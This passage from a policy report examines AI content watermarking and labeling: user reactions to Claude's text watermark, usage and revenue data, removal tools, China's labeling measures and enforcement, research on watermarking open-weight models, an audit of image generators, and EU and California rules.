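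One person in the article, a software engineer in Montenegro, had canceled in July, before the announcement. His reasons were declining service, limited access to Anthropic's best models and strong competitors, and the watermark only confirmed his decision. The founder of a digital agency said the change made him worry more about depending on a single supplier. Even among people who publicly blamed the watermark, it was sometimes one complaint among several. Adorno (2026), in *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude*, lists the watermark alongside usage limits and weak image and video features.

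People also announce cancellations for other reasons. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they were canceling over the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A few dozen farewell posts are therefore not unusual for a popular and expensive service. Headlines such as Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) made them sound like more.

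Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) therefore concluded that there was a real backlash but no evidence of a material loss of subscribers.

The statement is useful even though Anthropic had an interest in making it. Suppose a service has five million subscribers and normally loses 3 percent of them a month, or about 20,000 every four days. If 50 people announce on X that they are leaving, and 100 others leave quietly for each of them, cancellations over four days would rise by a quarter, which the company would notice. If only ten others leave for each, the rise would be 2.5 percent and easy to miss.

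But the statement covered only the first few days. It also didn't cover people who kept their subscriptions and used Claude less, or people who were about to subscribe and decided not to.

### Moving to Grok

The man in public policy said he was switching to Cursor and Grok 4.6 for programming and to Grok Bot for organizing his work and personal life. The Czech developer began looking at Chinese AI companies.

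Users who make these moves may still get marked text. Cursor is a coding tool that can run models from several companies, including Claude, whose text carries the watermark there too. xAI began marking text from Grok's API on November 7, less than three months after the policy worker said he was moving to Grok.

If someone uses Grok inside another company's tool, the text probably comes through that API, and the user may never learn whether it is marked. The announcement didn't cover Grok's own app, so people who use it may still get unmarked text.

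Anthropic had pointed out in August that other major developers would introduce watermarks under the same European code. A customer who believed this had less reason to leave, because learning a new tool might bring only a few months without a watermark. A rule with a known deadline can therefore reduce switching before every company has complied, though it has less effect on people who expect some companies never to comply.

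### Visits, logins and revenue since August

Claude's website received between 950 million and 1 billion visits a month from May to September, then a record 1.253 billion in October, a rise of 23.8 percent. 凤凰网 reported these Similarweb estimates in *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026). ChatGPT's visits rose by 2.15 percent in October to about 6 billion, while Gemini's fell by 0.15 percent to 2.64 billion. DeepSeek, the Chinese service, gained 4.73 percent, or about 15 million visits, compared with roughly 240 million for Claude.

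If 30 percent of Claude's use had disappeared in August, September would have had about 300 million fewer visits, an obvious drop, unless new users had replaced those who left. A loss of 1 percent would be 10 million visits, well within the normal variation between May and September. The figures therefore make a mass departure very unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

Website visits also exclude people who use the mobile app and companies that reach Claude through its API. The API accounts for about 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also reports that the share of new Claude users who were still active after six months had risen from 25 to 45 percent. This rise is weak evidence of the watermark's effect, because anyone with a six-month record in September had joined by March and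 spent most of that time without the watermark.

The people with the strongest objections use Claude for paid work, so corporate logins are a better guide to their behavior. Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimate of these logins, based on visits to the page employees reach after signing in through their company. They rose 14.1 percent in October and set a daily record in mid-November. Visits to the developer console rose 37 percent in October. But freelancers generally don't sign in through a corporate system, and several of the people who complained were self-employed.

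Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). It had more than doubled in the quarter before. This slowdown in growth has many possible explanations besides the watermark. InternetUA's *Виручка творця Claude підскочила до $16,8 млрд перед найбільшим IPO в історії* (2026) mentions a new OpenAI model in July, falling prices, cheaper Chinese competitors, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft moving to their own tools.

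Anthropic also lost business from customers who had been using Claude's answers to train other models. Those customers had provided 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the drop in their business could easily hide a small loss from the watermark.

Market share is also hard to interpret. Hale's June report put ChatGPT below 50 percent, while Graphite, a company that analyzes AI traffic with Similarweb, put it at about 80 percent for the same month. Graphite's estimate for September was 81.2 percent, so ChatGPT gained less than one point over the period in which Anthropic introduced its watermark. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) explains that this is a share of website and app sessions across six chatbots. The figure doesn't show which of the other five lost share.

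News about a company can change how many people use its chatbot. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic gained a large number of new users earlier in 2026, first because of Claude Code and then because of public support during its dispute with the US Defense Department. No gain or loss of that size is visible after the watermark announcement.

### How to isolate the effect of the watermark

To measure the watermark's effect, researchers need cases where the watermark varies but the model and its price stay the same. They could come close by comparing ChatGPT use in Europe, where OpenAI watermarks text by default, with use in the United States.

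The comparison works only if use would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both places. A feature that reached Americans first, or a national holiday, could also create a gap. The October figures can't be used for this test because they are worldwide totals.

Anthropic could run a cleaner test with its own records. It said in August that it would add watermarks to older Claude models over the following months. The watermark doesn't change a model's abilities or price, so if a model's use drops the week it gets the watermark while use of other Claude models stays level, the watermark is a likely cause. People who leave Claude entirely would lower the use of every model, so Anthropic would also need to check cancellations.

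xAI has perhaps the simplest measure. Because a team's administrator can turn off Grok's watermark, the customer can avoid the mark without giving up any quality or changing tools. The share of teams that turn it off would show how many businesses object enough to change a setting. It would miss administrators who never open the settings page, and individual employees have no say in it. But if only 1 percent of teams opted out when it was this easy, it would be hard to believe that many more would change providers for the same reason.

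Google's comparison of marked and unmarked Gemini answers doesn't show whether users would leave over a watermark, because they weren't reacting to an announcement that their text now carried one. An experiment could test this by telling one group of new subscribers about the watermark at sign-up, telling another group only later, and comparing how many in each group stay.

### Removing the mark instead of leaving

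Many more people looked into removing the watermark than publicly canceled. By August 13, a free removal tool by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer had over 4,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (SC Media, *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update*, 2026). Six days later it had more than 15,000 (Dellinger, *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark*, 2026). American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60 percent in a week.

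These numbers measure interest more than use. A star works like a bookmark and takes one click, and some people starred the project out of curiosity. The starting point for the 60 percent is also unknown, and some of those searches may have been about pictures.

It was also unclear whether the tools worked. Anthropic had not yet opened its detector to anyone, so neither the developers nor their users could check. SC Media reported that many tools dealt only with easier targets such as metadata. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* that Meyer built his first version in about five hours and did not guarantee success. By September, Jonniaux (2026) was warning in *Watermark sur Claude* that websites promising to erase Claude's mark were a scam. Pasting a client's confidential report into such a site may be riskier than leaving the watermark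 in.

Some users may prefer an unreliable watermark remover to switching chatbots. Suppose a freelancer puts the harm from the watermark at $50 a month. Switching to a chatbot without one would avoid that harm, but she values the loss in quality at $35 a month and the inconvenience at $10, so she would be $5 better off. A remover takes $5 worth of her time each month. If she thinks it has a 50% chance of working, it reduces her expected harm by $25, so she would be $20 better off using it and staying with Claude. She would prefer the remover to switching as long as she thinks it works more than 20% of the time.

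Removing the watermark harms the AI company much less than switching providers, because the company keeps the subscriber. Either way, readers get text without a usable mark. Stable visits and subscriptions are therefore weak evidence that the marking rule is working, since they would look the same if every worried user stayed and ran each document through a remover. A researcher could test for removal by asking volunteers for texts they wrote with Claude and running Anthropic's detector on both the original answers and the versions they sent out.

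European law may limit some watermark removers. If a remover uses AI to rewrite the text, its provider may have to mark the new version, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026). A regulator could enforce this against a company that sells removal as a service, but it would be much harder to enforce against free code that people run on their own computers.

### What the critics objected to

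John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that "no two synonyms carry the exact same meaning", so a writing tool should always look for the best word. He accepts that a model has to balance quality against speed and cost, because the user benefits from all three, but he objects that the watermark affects word choice for somebody else's purposes. He also criticizes Anthropic for first announcing the watermark without explaining how it worked.

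Gruber describes a watermark that favors words from a secret list. His complaint about quality applies more to that design than to Claude's, which leaves the odds of each word unchanged. Chatbots choose at random between suitable words even without a watermark, so a writer who wants the single best word every time is objecting to that randomness.

His objection about whose interests the tool serves is harder to answer. The user pays for the chatbot, but the watermark serves readers and regulators. Better engineering can keep the watermark from harming the prose, but it can't give most users a reason to want it. Defenders have to argue that readers' interests count too. Aadit Sheth, who co-founded a company that helps executives with their communications, argued on X that audiences should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's own thinking.

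Meyer, who developed the removal tool, says he supports "content attribution" and objects only to this method. He says it "treats authorship as a binary thing", making no distinction between Claude writing a whole report and only revising it.

Anthropic replies that the watermark was never meant to establish authorship and shows only that Claude was probably involved. This is correct, but it doesn't help the Czech developer much if his client ignores the distinction. In the experiments on news headlines, readers took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article, so he has some reason to worry. Anthropic could reduce the problem by explaining in its detector report that a positive result may come from a translation or an edit, although clients may not read the explanation.

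Slashdot readers suggested another option, in which people who want help with their writing ask the chatbot for comments and make the changes themselves, so the finished text is their own. This takes longer, but users do not have to leave, and many supporters of labeling would welcome the change in behavior.

The legal risk is also smaller than some users seemed to think. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* advises that the watermark may not matter much to most companies, because the law generally doesn't require them to disclose every use of AI. A freelancer who used Claude under a contract that forbids AI was already breaking the contract before August, and the watermark only makes the client more likely to find out.

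Willison argued in 2024 that watermarks were ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could always choose a chatbot without one. The European rule removes much of that disadvantage by binding the main providers. On effectiveness, Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* defends the more modest goal of making evasion harder, so that most AI content from popular models remains identifiable. It accepts that watermarks will be of limited use when the stakes are high.

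## China's rules for AI companies, platforms and app stores

If a labeling rule covers only AI companies, customers can switch to a company it doesn't cover. China has tried to make switching less useful by also applying its labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, to the platforms that carry AI content, the app stores that distribute AI tools and the people who post the results.

Providers have two main duties under the official text, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). They must put a machine-readable mark in the metadata of every AI-generated file, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. They must also add a visible label to content that could confuse the public. The rules don't clearly define that category, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's review *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026).

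A national standard specifies the format of the visible label. According to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, a picture's label must measure at least 5 percent of the shortest side, and an audio clip can carry either a spoken notice or a Morse-style rhythm for "AI". This leaves companies less room to hide the label than India's requirement that it be "prominent".

China's requirements for hidden marks are weaker than Europe's. China requires only metadata, which screenshots and copied text lose, and encourages watermarks without requiring them. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the AI company Zhipu adds a disclaimer to text that users copy from its chatbot. Anyone can easily delete that disclaimer.

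### What happens to an uploaded video

*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses the story of Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, to show what the rules were meant to fix. In August 2025, Wang posted a video of his "new Maybach", and old friends phoned to ask for loans. The car was AI-generated, and Wang drove a van worth less than a tenth as much.

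A month later, Wang would have had to declare that the video was AI-generated, and the platform would have had to check the file's metadata for an AI mark. Platforms must label a video as AI-generated if they find a mark, as possibly AI-generated if there is no mark but the user declares AI use, and as "suspected" if there is neither but their software detects traces of AI. In each case, the platform must also add its own name or code to the metadata, which helps investigators trace how the file spread.

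App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and, if so, check their labeling documents. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so.

The measures set no penalties and refer regulators to other laws. Xiong, in *The Label Mandate*, puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which would be a small sum for a large technology company. Losing access to customers is a more serious threat. In November 2025, regulators ordered a group of apps to correct their labeling and removed some from app stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

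### Paying for a picture without the label

Article 9 lets a user ask for output with no visible label. The provider may agree if its terms explain that the user is now responsible for labeling and it keeps records for at least six months. The metadata mark must stay in the file.

Under Article 9, an estate agent who wants pictures of rooms with AI-generated furniture for a printed brochure can get copies without a visible label. But if the agent uploads the same files to a property website that counts as a platform, the site has to read the metadata and put a label beside the pictures. The exemption therefore matters mostly for print, private use and work that someone else will label later.

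Article 9 could still keep many customers in the regulated market. If a visible label costs the agent $80 a month in lost business, and a foreign generator without one would cost $30 in lower quality and extra trouble, the agent has a reason to leave. If a Chinese provider sells copies without the visible label for $15, the agent is better off staying, and the government keeps both the metadata and the provider's records. Those records could lead the police to someone making a fake disaster video, so Article 9 should appeal more to people who dislike how a label looks than to people who fear being traced.

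ByteDance, which created TikTok, offers unlabeled output in several ways. Its Dreamina service gives free users labeled pictures and sells unlabeled ones to subscribers, while its Dramart service points users to an unlabeled option and explains their legal duties. Its overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, omits the visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. According to OCPL, how much providers profit from Article 9 is speculative. It is equally uncertain how many of the paying customers would otherwise have used overseas services.

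### What the government has counted

By early 2026, according to Xinhua, the main AI services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and leading platforms had put notices on more than 220 million, or about one for every 680 labeled outputs. Most chatbot answers never reach social media, so this gap isn't evidence that platforms missed the rest. The 150 billion also includes answers read only by the person who asked for them, so the public may not have seen many labels.

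The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, also publishes the results of its campaigns. The table gives its rounded totals.

| Campaign | Main target | Items removed | Accounts penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | AI misuse, before the measures applied | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| Announced February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | 543,000 | 13,400 |
| From April 2026, first phase | AI misuse | 6 million | 26,000 |
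| May to July 2026 | Unlabeled short videos, with or without AI | 241,000 | 21,000 |
| Second phase, to September 2026 | AI misuse | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

The February campaign is the most relevant to labeling. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action the government disclosed under the new rule. But TechNode (2026) reports that the violations included impersonation and invented events, so many of the posts might have been removed even if they had been labeled.

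The two largest totals are even less informative about labels. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports both phases of that campaign, which also acted against thousands of websites and AI products. The example cases in the regulator's September notice concern matters such as vulgar videos, fake rescue scenes and harm to children, and none is mainly about a missing label.

The short-video campaign also went beyond AI. Its published cases are staged scenes, such as actors posing as delivery riders with babies, which the regulator wanted labeled as fiction. Platforms corrected or added labels 1.275 million times in about two months, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). That is five times the number of videos they removed, which suggests that platforms usually fixed the label instead of deleting the video. The regulator also said that some small and medium-sized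 platforms hadn't enforced the rule strictly.

In April 2026 the regulator acted against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content effectively: Dreamina, the character app Catbox and the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut. It ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The case shows that the government was checking compliance and that one of China's biggest AI companies still didn't comply fully almost eight months after the rule took effect.

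Removal counts are hard to interpret because a rising total can mean more violations or more inspectors. They can also be small relative to the amount of content produced. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts 2025 production of AI audio and video clips at more than 2 billion, or about 5.5 million a day. The 543,000 items in the February campaign would be about a tenth of one day's output.

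Xinhua also cites a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found that users had become nearly 40 percent more skeptical of unfamiliar content since the rules took effect. Without details of how the team measured this, it's hard to know what the figure means. More skepticism isn't necessarily good, because people in the label experiments described earlier also became more doubtful of true claims. The team also found that investigators traced one fake news story in 12 hours instead of the usual 72, which is a more specific result but describes a single case.

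### What outside observers have found

There is less independent evidence, and it is less favorable. In February 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found "an abundance" of unlabeled AI videos on Chinese social media. Many showed plausible landscapes and ancient towns that don't exist. In early June, after another campaign had begun, Zilan Qian, who wrote OCPL's review, still found many unlabeled AI videos on Rednote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese) and WeChat's video channels.

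These observations show that some AI content goes unlabeled despite the rule, but not how much, because neither writer counted a random sample. A better test would copy Indicator's audits of Western platforms. Researchers could post clips from Chinese generators on Douyin and Rednote, some with their metadata and some without, along with real footage to measure how often platforms mislabel it as AI.

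Content that is only partly AI-generated is particularly hard to detect. Qian cites commercial detectors that identified 91 percent of fully AI-generated images but only 55 percent of real images that AI had partly changed. The Chengdu agent's picture, a real room with invented furniture, is of the second kind. Accuracy can also fall by up to 40 percentage points on images from a generator that is new to the detector.

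Platforms also wrongly flag human work as AI-generated. Rednote and Weibo users complain that this happens to posts they wrote themselves from popular templates, and some digital artists livestream their work to prove that a person is drawing it. Rednote receives about 9 million posts a day. If people made 8 million of those and the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, 80,000 human posts would get an AI notice every day. China's standard sets no minimum accuracy for platforms' detectors.

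Platforms also differ in how strictly they enforce the rules. ChinaTalk argues that none wants to be the strictest while its rivals let content circulate freely. Rednote is a partial exception. In February, after users complained about realistic Seedance videos of public figures, it said it would limit the reach of undeclared AI posts (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Between January and April it handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct, over 800,000 of which involved accounts run by AI. Qian attributes Rednote's approach to its business, which depends on people feeling that they are talking to other people. A site that earns money from any kind of traffic has less reason to be strict.

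### Label removal for 9.9 yuan

People still sell label removal in China despite the ban on it. Xinhua's reporters searched large shopping and social media sites for "AI mark removal" and found basic tools for 9.9 yuan, about $1.40, and custom work for thousands of yuan. Besides cropping the picture, sellers now wipe the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms, because a video that one site flags may pass on another.

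Qian reports that people have used AI companies' general watermark-removal features to erase the visible labels those same companies had put on their images. Others found that downloading a picture in a different way left the label off.

A user who can remove a label for $1.40 has little reason to pay for a VPN and learn a foreign tool, so the removal trade, like Article 9, helps keep users with Chinese providers. Under Article 9, however, the file still carries a mark and the provider keeps a record. The removal service may leave neither, in which case the platform has to rely on its own detector.

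### How the parts of the chain support each other

Platforms must add a visible notice to content that carries the provider's hidden mark. Their duty also means that content can still be labeled after the mark is lost.

In a hypothetical example, users upload 1,000 AI videos to a platform, and 600 still have the AI provider's mark in their metadata. If creators declare a quarter of the other 400, and software detects 40 percent of the remaining 300, the platform labels 600 + 100 + 120, or 820. Without providers' marks, the same rates of declaration and detection would label only 550. A detector that misses most of the AI videos it checks can therefore still be useful as a last step, but it is a poor replacement for the mark.

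Binding platforms also changes the decision to leave a provider. In the switching condition given earlier, a user leaves when L, the harm from the label, exceeds Q + S, the lost quality and the switching cost. That assumes leaving gets rid of the label. If the platform will label the content anyway with probability *p*, leaving avoids only part of the harm, and the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)L > Q + S.

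Suppose L is $90 and Q + S, which includes the trouble of using a VPN, is $60. If the rule applies only to providers, leaving saves the user $90, so the user leaves. If the platform catches 40 percent of unmarked videos, leaving saves only $54, so the user stays. A penalty for undeclared content, such as Rednote's limit on reach, makes leaving even less attractive.

The duty on app stores makes noncompliant tools harder to find. Phone makers including Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo run app stores in China and now recheck apps they have already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). An AI service must also register with the government before it opens to the public, and its documents must explain how it labels content. A company that refuses cannot lawfully offer the service to the Chinese public.

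All this depends on China's control over foreign services. China blocks many foreign websites, which raises S for anyone who wants a generator outside the system. But videos made with blocked tools can still reach Chinese platforms. ChinaTalk reports that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media, partly because Chinese models avoid subversive jokes. It also reports that the clips lacked metadata Chinese platforms could use. If half of the 1,000 videos in the example came from such tools, the platform would label about 685 instead of 820.

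Nobody appears to have measured how many Chinese users moved to foreign tools because of the labels. The number of people in China using generative AI rose from 515 million in June 2025 to 602 million in figures Xinhua reported in April 2026. A mass departure is therefore unlikely, though a small one could go unnoticed amid such fast growth, and many people use several tools.

### What other countries could copy

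The platform's duty to read a mark and show a notice is the easiest part of China's rules to adopt elsewhere, because it doesn't require a national firewall. India already has a version. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube under European law, argues that platforms carry significant responsibility because people can easily remove the marks that generators add. Western platforms also have an advantage over Chinese ones, since many popular generators and platforms already support C2PA.

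Governments could also require app stores to check AI apps. This would do less in an open market, where users can open an unlabeled generator in a web browser. If browser access lowers Q + S from $60 to $20 in the example, a platform that catches 40 percent of unmarked videos no longer keeps the user from leaving, and would have to catch more than 78 percent to do so. Detectors are unlikely to reach that rate for edited photographs or unfamiliar generators, so other countries would probably see more displacement than China with the same quality of platform enforcement.

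Other countries would find it much harder to copy China's blocking of foreign services and its requirement that AI companies register before launch, and they have good reasons not to. Police can use the records that help them find fraudsters to find satirists too. Enforcement in China also follows the government's interests. ChinaTalk found that AI clips mocking the United States circulated with little trouble, while political dissent was rare. A regulator that can order platforms to treat a video as "suspected" AI could use that power against genuine footage that embarrasses it.

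A large market can replace some of this control, as Europe's did with OpenAI and Anthropic, but only over companies with revenue to lose there. Even China's government has not made ByteDance put visible labels on its overseas videos by default. A small country without Europe's market or China's firewall would depend mostly on marks that larger governments had already required.

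## Open-weight models that anyone can run without a mark

The text watermarks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on those companies running their own models, because their servers generate the answers and mark them. Users can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and generate answers on their own computers, so the developer can't control whether those answers carry a mark.

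A model's weights are the numbers a computer uses to score every word that could come next. A separate, much simpler program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word, and most text watermarks are part of that program. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can replace that program and get unmarked text without having to remove a watermark. For this reason, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, consider such watermarks unsuitable for open-source models.

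Image generators have the same weakness, because many add the watermark in an extra step after they finish the picture. Provenance metadata has a further weakness, because providers sign it with a secret key that a program on the user's own computer can't easily hide from the user. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) tells companies to keep their signing keys confidential, except where this isn't possible, such as when a system runs locally.

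### Building the mark into the weights

Researchers have tried to solve this by changing the model's weights so that its own scores favor certain words. The mark should then appear no matter which program picks the words.

One way to watermark an open-weight model's output is to train the model on watermarked text until it reproduces the pattern by itself. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes training Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, this way. The model learned the watermark but lost it after further training on ordinary web text.

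That is a serious problem because people change open models all the time. A company may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents. A hobbyist may quantize it, storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a laptop, or merge it with another model. They may remove a watermark without meaning to. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested existing watermarking methods against such changes and found that the marks didn't last.

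*WAPITI* (2024) proposes copying the watermark from the original model into its fine-tuned versions, and reports that this also defends against removal by fine-tuning. This helps developers who want every version to carry the watermark, but anyone who doesn't want it can skip the copying.

The most recent attempt, OpenStamp, changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each word. It sorts passages into groups by meaning and gives each group its own secret list of favored words. If somebody rewords a marked sentence, the new sentence will usually fall into the same group, so any favored words that remain still count as evidence of the mark.

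The detector compares how likely a passage is under the marked model with how likely it is under the original. If the words in a 200-word passage are on average 5 percent more likely under the marked model, the whole passage is about 17,000 times more likely (1.05 to the 200th power). This ratio isn't the probability that AI wrote the passage. Bakshi and colleagues warn that the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source, so no single threshold guarantees the same false positive rate everywhere. A school would need to test the detector on real student essays before relying on it.

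In experiments by Bakshi and colleagues, the detector found at least 99 percent of marked passages with a false positive rate of 1 percent. On one of the same sets of passages, an earlier method called GaussMark found only 64 percent with one of the two models tested and 40 percent with the other. The team also reports that further training removes its mark less easily than earlier ones. This is progress, but most of the earlier marks were weak, and both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

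OpenStamp also can't help with models that are already public. The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had both versions could work out the watermark by comparing them. Bakshi and colleagues have released marked versions of four popular open models, which show that the method works, but people can still get the unmarked originals.

No government can recall the unmarked models already released, but they will become outdated. If every developer put a durable mark in its new releases, users who insisted on an unmarked model would have to accept a wider gap in quality each year. That gap could close again if even one leading developer didn't mark its models.

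### An audit of 50 image generators

Many people use open models through websites and apps that run the models for them. These services could add a mark as easily as any other company. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig checked how many did.

They chose 50 popular image generators, mostly from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "A PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. Then they searched the files, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks.

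Only 19 of the 50 services (38 percent) marked their pictures, and five of those marked just some of them. The share that did so varied greatly with how the service got its model.

| Type of service | Services tested | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own model | 10 | 8 |
| Uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Own brand, model not disclosed | 15 | 3 |

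Most of the open models came from two companies, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Nine of the API services named a model from one of them, and four of the nine marked at least some pictures. Nearly all of the ten Hugging Face services also used these companies' models, and including all ten brings the total to six of 19 services, or 32 percent. This is only a rough measure of open models, because Black Forest Labs also sells models that it doesn't release.

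The clearest comparison comes from Stability AI, whose own website, DreamStudio, put an invisible watermark in its pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in pictures they made with three Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face's test pages. Stability AI had published watermarking software, but it was up to whoever ran the model to use it.

Even when services marked their pictures, the marks were often weak. Twelve services used metadata, which a social media platform may strip from an upload, and only eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini used both. Nine services added visible labels, but five of those let users turn them off, in some cases by paying for a subscription, so some companies were already selling pictures without visible labels.

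The audit took place more than a year before the European duty applied, so it doesn't measure compliance. It may also have missed watermarks that companies hadn't disclosed. Rerunning the test with the detection software that Rijsbosch and colleagues published would show whether the smaller services have caught up with the large ones. If they haven't, users who want unmarked pictures still have many websites to choose from.

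### Hosted services and home computers

A regulator can find a website that runs an open model more easily than a person who runs the same model at home. The website has an address, customers and usually a payment company, while the person at home may be unknown to anyone else.

Any estimate of how much AI content comes from self-hosted models is largely a guess. There is no central record of what people generate on private computers, and download counts are a poor substitute, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes a million pictures with it.

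Suppose open-weight models make 200 of every 1,000 AI pictures, 150 through hosted services and 50 on people's own computers. If hosted services mark 32 percent of their pictures, as the audit's count of services might suggest, 48 of the 150 carry a mark. Raising that rate to 80 percent, the rate among companies with their own models, would add 72 marked pictures. No one knows how to mark everything made on home computers, but doing so would add at most 50. At these rates, regulators gain more from hosted services as long as those services make more than about two-thirds of the open-weight pictures.

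Hosted services are also easier for ordinary users to switch to than running a model themselves. In the earlier example, a label cost the estate agent $360 a year in lost inquiries. If running an open model in the office cost $600 for a graphics card and $120 a year in poorer pictures, the agent would lose $720 in the first year and wouldn't switch that year. But if a website ran the same model without marking the images, at the same price as the agent's current generator, the agent would lose only the $120 a year and would switch.

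Those costs are falling. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect smaller models to make it increasingly easy to generate pictures at home. For text, the best open-weight models are usually only months behind the best closed ones. That gap can matter a great deal to a programmer with a difficult task, but it matters very little to someone who wants 500 fake hotel reviews, because last year's models can already write those. In the switching condition, Q is therefore close to zero for some of the uses that worry lawmakers most.

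### Europe regulates the system and spares the model

European law also distinguishes between services and bare models. The AI Act's marking duty applies to AI systems, which people can use directly. A model becomes a system only when it is combined with other parts, such as a chat window. According to the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), providers of open-source systems must mark output like any other provider, even if the system is free and the provider is outside the European Union. Someone who publishes only an open-source model has no such duty.

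A website that lets Europeans make pictures with Stable Diffusion must mark them. A company that builds its own chatbot on an open model, even for internal use, can also become a provider with a marking duty. But if a student downloads a bare model and runs it at home to write an essay, the law may not require anyone to mark the text, because the developer published a model and not a system, and the guidelines give students' homework as an example of personal use with no labeling duty.

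The first draft of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in December 2025, required signatories releasing open-weight models to "implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". A second draft followed on March 5, 2026, which Agence Europe covered under the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. The final Code, published in June, dropped the requirement, and signatories who make models are only "encouraged" to build in a watermark.

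The final Code also requires signatories to prohibit their customers from deliberately removing metadata marks. For open-source releases, a note about this prohibition in the documentation is enough.

The retreat is understandable, because the Act's marking duty doesn't apply to models, though some of its other rules do, and the Code can't add duties to the Act. In December 2025 there was also no proven way to make a text watermark survive ordinary changes to an open model, so developers might have spent money on marks that the first fine-tuning removed. Still, model developers are the easiest group to regulate. As Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, only a few organizations can build an advanced image model, while many small companies build apps on top of them. Of the 40 services they tested outside Hugging Face, only three had providers in EU countries. European regulators now have to pursue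 those small companies one at a time, often abroad.

### California's rules for licences and download sites

California's AI Transparency Act puts more pressure on the people who distribute models. Lawmakers postponed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, when Europe's marking duty also took effect, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, but not text, and offer a free tool to detect it.

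TechInformed reports that the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. A company that doesn't comply faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The National Law Review notes that each day counts separately, so a violation that lasts 30 days could cost $150,000.

Under California's statute, a company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to add the mark. If the company learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add the mark, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

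The 96-hour revocation rule makes sense when a company sells API access, because it knows its customers and can cut them off. It works poorly for open releases. Common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant their permissions irrevocably, so a developer covered by the Act may have to write a different licence. The developer also doesn't know who has downloaded the model and usually won't learn what they did with it, and unless it learns, the 96 hours never start. Even if the developer revokes a licence, the user still has a copy of the model.

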